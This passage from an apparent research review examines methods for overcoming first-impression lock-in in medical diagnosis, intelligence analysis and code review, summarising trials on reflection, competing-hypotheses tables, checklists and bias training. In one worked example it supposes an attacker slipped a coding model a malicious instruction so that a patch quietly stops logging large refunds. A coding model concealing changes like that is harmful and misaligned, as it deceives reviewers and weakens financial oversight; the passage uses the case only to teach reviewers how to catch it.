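| None | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 seconds |
| List findings that support the diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 seconds |
| List findings that contradict it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 seconds |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 seconds |

The average score rose from 0.22 to 0.26, or about one extra correct diagnosis in 25 cases. The gains didn't differ significantly between the groups. This weakens the case for the popular advice to search for contrary evidence, since the physicians who looked for supporting evidence improved at least as much. But the group without instructions gained the least, and the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from giving people something to look for. The physicians had also been told to make their first diagnoses quickly, so the second look may partly have made up for haste.

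In earlier trials, doctors had to do more. They listed the evidence for and against their first diagnosis, named other plausible diagnoses, and tested each in the same way. According to Mamede and colleagues, accuracy on complex cases rose by 40% or more, compared with about 20% in the Swiss trial. The full procedure took five to seven minutes per case, which the researchers consider too long for ordinary practice.

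Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, report a much larger improvement among experts. Nine kidney specialists with more than ten years' experience and six residents in the same specialty each diagnosed ten cases. They committed to a first diagnosis after reading only the main complaint and some background, then received the rest of the case and analysed it by a prescribed method. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6%, and the residents' from 40% to 70%.

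These figures don't show that the analysis helped, because the doctors also had far more information the second time. Bass and colleagues had no control group that received the same information without a prescribed method, and doctors in such a group might have improved just as much.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about lock-in. The published percentages imply that the 15 doctors corrected 51 of their 98 wrong first diagnoses and abandoned only 2 of their 52 right ones. The specialists, with ten years of experience, were about as likely as the residents to change their answers, though with so few people a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The doctors left the other 47 wrong diagnoses uncorrected, even though each case contained enough information to solve it. Some of those errors may reflect lock-in and others a lack of knowledge. A comparison group that saw each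 complete case at once would have helped to separate the two.

Experts don't always use the method they are asked to use. For half of the cases, Bass and colleagues asked the doctors to draw a diagram of the possible causes and work through it. The residents almost always did so, but the specialists didn't draw one for 70% of the cases. The specialists always followed the other method, though, which was to list possible diagnoses and compare each with the findings.

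### When reflection backfires

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested the fuller procedure on 186 students in Ireland. One group gave only a first impression of each of four cases. The other two also had to list alternatives (two in one group, six in the other), note the evidence for and against each, and then rank them.

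| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis somewhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

The differences in final accuracy weren't significant, so the procedure may have done no harm, but it didn't produce a large improvement. In almost 30% of cases, students wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose a different one. They switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one 40 times and from a wrong one to a right one 30 times.

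A list of alternatives helps only someone who knows enough to tell which one fits best. The students probably lacked that knowledge, as did the residents who fell for distracting clues. Another explanation, suggested by Lambe and colleagues, is that students already reason slowly and deliberately, so a procedure that makes them do so adds little. Either way, the students' results are a poor guide to how much experts would gain.

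Lambe and colleagues had also worried that asking for many alternatives would strengthen the first idea, because a student who struggles to think of six other diagnoses might conclude that there are no good ones. They found no sign of this, since confidence changed equally little in both groups. But the students asked for six alternatives listed only about three on average, so asking reviewers for two is probably enough.

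### A table of explanations and evidence

Intelligence agencies use a more elaborate method of comparing alternatives, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) explains that such techniques became a standard part of analysts' training after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons. The US government says that Heuer's method counters primacy effects, confirmation bias and premature closure.

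The analyst writes the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. Row by row, she scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She deletes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the explanations. Then she adds up only the negative scores, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, she checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items and notes what future evidence would change it.

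Suppose the programmer notices that a patch also stops the billing system from logging refunds above $10,000. This could be a mistake, harmless cleanup because another part of the system now logs them, or deliberate concealment, perhaps because an attacker slipped the coding model a malicious instruction.

| Fact about the patch | Mistake | Harmless tidying | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only refunds above $10,000 go unlogged | −1 | −1 | +2 |
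| The description doesn't mention logging | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| A test of the logging is still there and now fails | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| The code follows the project's style rules | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total of negative scores** | **−1** | **−3** | **−2** |

She deletes the fact about style because it fits all three explanations equally well. The explanation that ranks first is a mistake, with a total of −1. Filling in the table also makes her consider how well the failing test fits with concealment. It fits badly, because an attacker would probably have removed the test too.

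But the scoring ignores evidence that supports an explanation, as well as how common each explanation was to begin with. Suppose the three remaining facts are respectively 8 times, twice and one-eighth as likely under concealment as under a mistake. Multiplying these likelihood ratios gives:

8 × 2 × ⅛ = 2

Together, the facts favour concealment over a mistake by 2 to 1. If mistakes are 100 times as common as concealment, a mistake is still 50 times as likely as concealment, and the table is right to rank it first. If an attacker has already tampered with several patches, so that the two explanations start out equally likely, concealment is twice as likely as a mistake, but the table would still rank the mistake first.

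### Testing the table on analysts

Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to learn the method before or after a test. In the test, the analysts had to judge which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it. The researchers could use these figures to calculate the right probabilities with Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent.

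Analysts who used the table were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for those who worked in their own way. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The difference between the groups wasn't significant, but the 95% interval runs from 2 points less error with the table to 11 points more, so a large benefit is unlikely on this task.

The method made analysts much better at judging which characteristics were informative. The ratings of those who used it had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But this apparently didn't help them estimate probabilities more accurately, perhaps because the scoring rule discards much of what they had learned.

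Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the same analysts' worksheets in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the negative evidence, while 19 combined evidence for and against. Only 3 trained analysts took account of the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. The right tribe was chosen by 9 of 25 trained analysts and 8 of 24 untrained ones.

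Many of the untrained analysts had also drawn a table without being asked, so the trial compares the official method with what analysts do anyway. It can't show whether a table is better than no table. A defender of the method could argue that analysts need it for messy evidence, where nobody knows the exact probabilities. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a harder one. That is plausible but untested, since a table might be most useful when there is too much evidence to remember.

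The analysts in this trial also saw all the evidence at once, so they had no early verdict to abandon. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested the table with 24 employees of a research company, who received, in four rounds, 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Half of the participants had worked as intelligence analysts, typically for nearly ten years. The early evidence favoured either a crewman's error or sabotage, but the researchers judged that the full evidence best supported a spark from static electricity.

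On average, people with and without the table still ranked the crewman's error first at the end. Confidence in the spark rose from 23% to 32% with the table and fell from 30% to 29% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants also disagreed with some of the researchers' ratings of the evidence, so their final answers may have been reasonable.

Cheikes and colleagues also measured how strongly people's confidence in an explanation correlated with the weight they gave to later evidence for it. Among people who had never been analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without the table and 0.19 with it. Among former analysts, it was 0.18 without the table and 0.30 with it, which wasn't a significant difference. The table may therefore reduce confirmation bias in novices but not in former analysts, who showed less bias without it. Each of these four groups had only five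 to seven people. Those with the table also rated evidence as it arrived, while the others rated it all at the end.

A simpler exercise may provide some of the same benefit. Dhami and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which people discounted conflicting evidence less after imagining how they would have responded if it had supported their view. When the refund test fails, the programmer could ask whether she would have questioned the test if it had passed. If not, she has no good reason to start by blaming the test. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, similarly note that people naturally find reasons for the explanation they favour but can produce contrary reasons when someone requires them to.

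### Checklists that send the reviewer back

Mamede and colleagues cite two trials from 2013 in which Sibbald and others gave doctors checklists for verifying a first diagnosis. Accuracy improved substantially in both trials, one of which tested experts. In the other, which involved examining the heart, reconsidering the diagnosis helped only when doctors could go back to the patient's findings. Checklists therefore seem to work by making doctors re-examine the findings, and to do little for doctors who can't.

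The same distinction matters in code review. The programmer can tick "I have considered unusual cases" from memory, but she may be wrong, like the chess players who sincerely reported searching for a better move. To answer "Which test covers an invoice with a value of zero?", she has to open the tests. A team could base such questions on mistakes its coding model has made.

A checklist could also narrow the search to the items on it, as GPT-4's review seemed to do for developers. A short list may be safer, since a single comment about one kind of bug didn't make reviewers overlook other kinds.

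A good trial of a code-review checklist would therefore plant some flaws that the list covers and some that it doesn't. All the reviewers would record a first verdict and then look at the patch again for the same length of time, half with the checklist and half without. The Swiss physicians improved slightly without any instructions, so comparing the checklist group with reviewers who get no second look would attribute the effect of the extra time to the checklist. The trial would also need both senior and junior programmers, because a question that helps a junior may cover only what a senior already knows.

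### Questions about an AI's plan

Prompts can also make people question the AI's approach instead of its finished output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on 214 people recruited online without selecting for expertise. Each person reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

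Participants first rated whether the work was ready to use. One group then identified an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another group chose the most important step and predicted what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback.

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Yet participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful than looking for assumptions.

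The two exercises differed in content as well as in the kind of thinking they required. In the assumptions exercise, people chose between a possible assumption and a false alternative that an AI had written for each step, whereas the "what if" question was a fixed template. The assumptions exercise may have worked better because it supplied specific information about the plan. That group also had 45 people at the end, compared with 60 in the control group. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the difference to dropout. If the less patient people left, those who remained may have been more careful from the start.

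A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions exercise cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with the control group. But it also shows more accurate feedback on tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show the opposite. The simplest explanation is that the model was predicting the odds of inaccurate feedback, not accurate feedback, in which case it supports the assumptions exercise. Until someone checks this, the trial is weak evidence that the exercise is better than no prompt.

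None of the participants was an expert reviewing work in their own field. A senior engineer may already know what a plan assumes, or may be so used to those assumptions that she no longer notices them. Testing the exercise on engineers would show which is more common.

### Teaching people about their biases

A course on cognitive biases leaves the reviewer to decide what to examine. Norman doubts that such courses reduce diagnostic errors, and quotes Daniel Kahneman's view that "little can be achieved without a considerable investment of effort". People often don't notice their own biases, so the developers who reviewed the five-file patch, for example, might have taken a warning about file order as good advice for someone else.

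Training has produced better results in forecasting. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes a four-year series of tournaments in which people estimated the probability of world events. Less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then occurs scores 0.3² = 0.09. A 10% improvement would lower that score to 0.081, equivalent to a forecast of about 71.5%.

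This is a small gain, but the lesson also took little effort. The lesson improved probability estimates in general, which could help a reviewer who starts out too confident, but the result doesn't show whether people became more willing to abandon a wrong first verdict.

Practice with feedback may also help. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which people played a video game that measured their confirmation bias, explained it, and gave them personal feedback while they practised. A single session reduced the bias for at least two months. This doesn't contradict Norman, because the experiment didn't measure mistakes at work. A software team could test the idea on real mistakes by telling half of its reviewers which of their approved patches later needed fixing, then comparing how many faulty patches each half approved over the following months.
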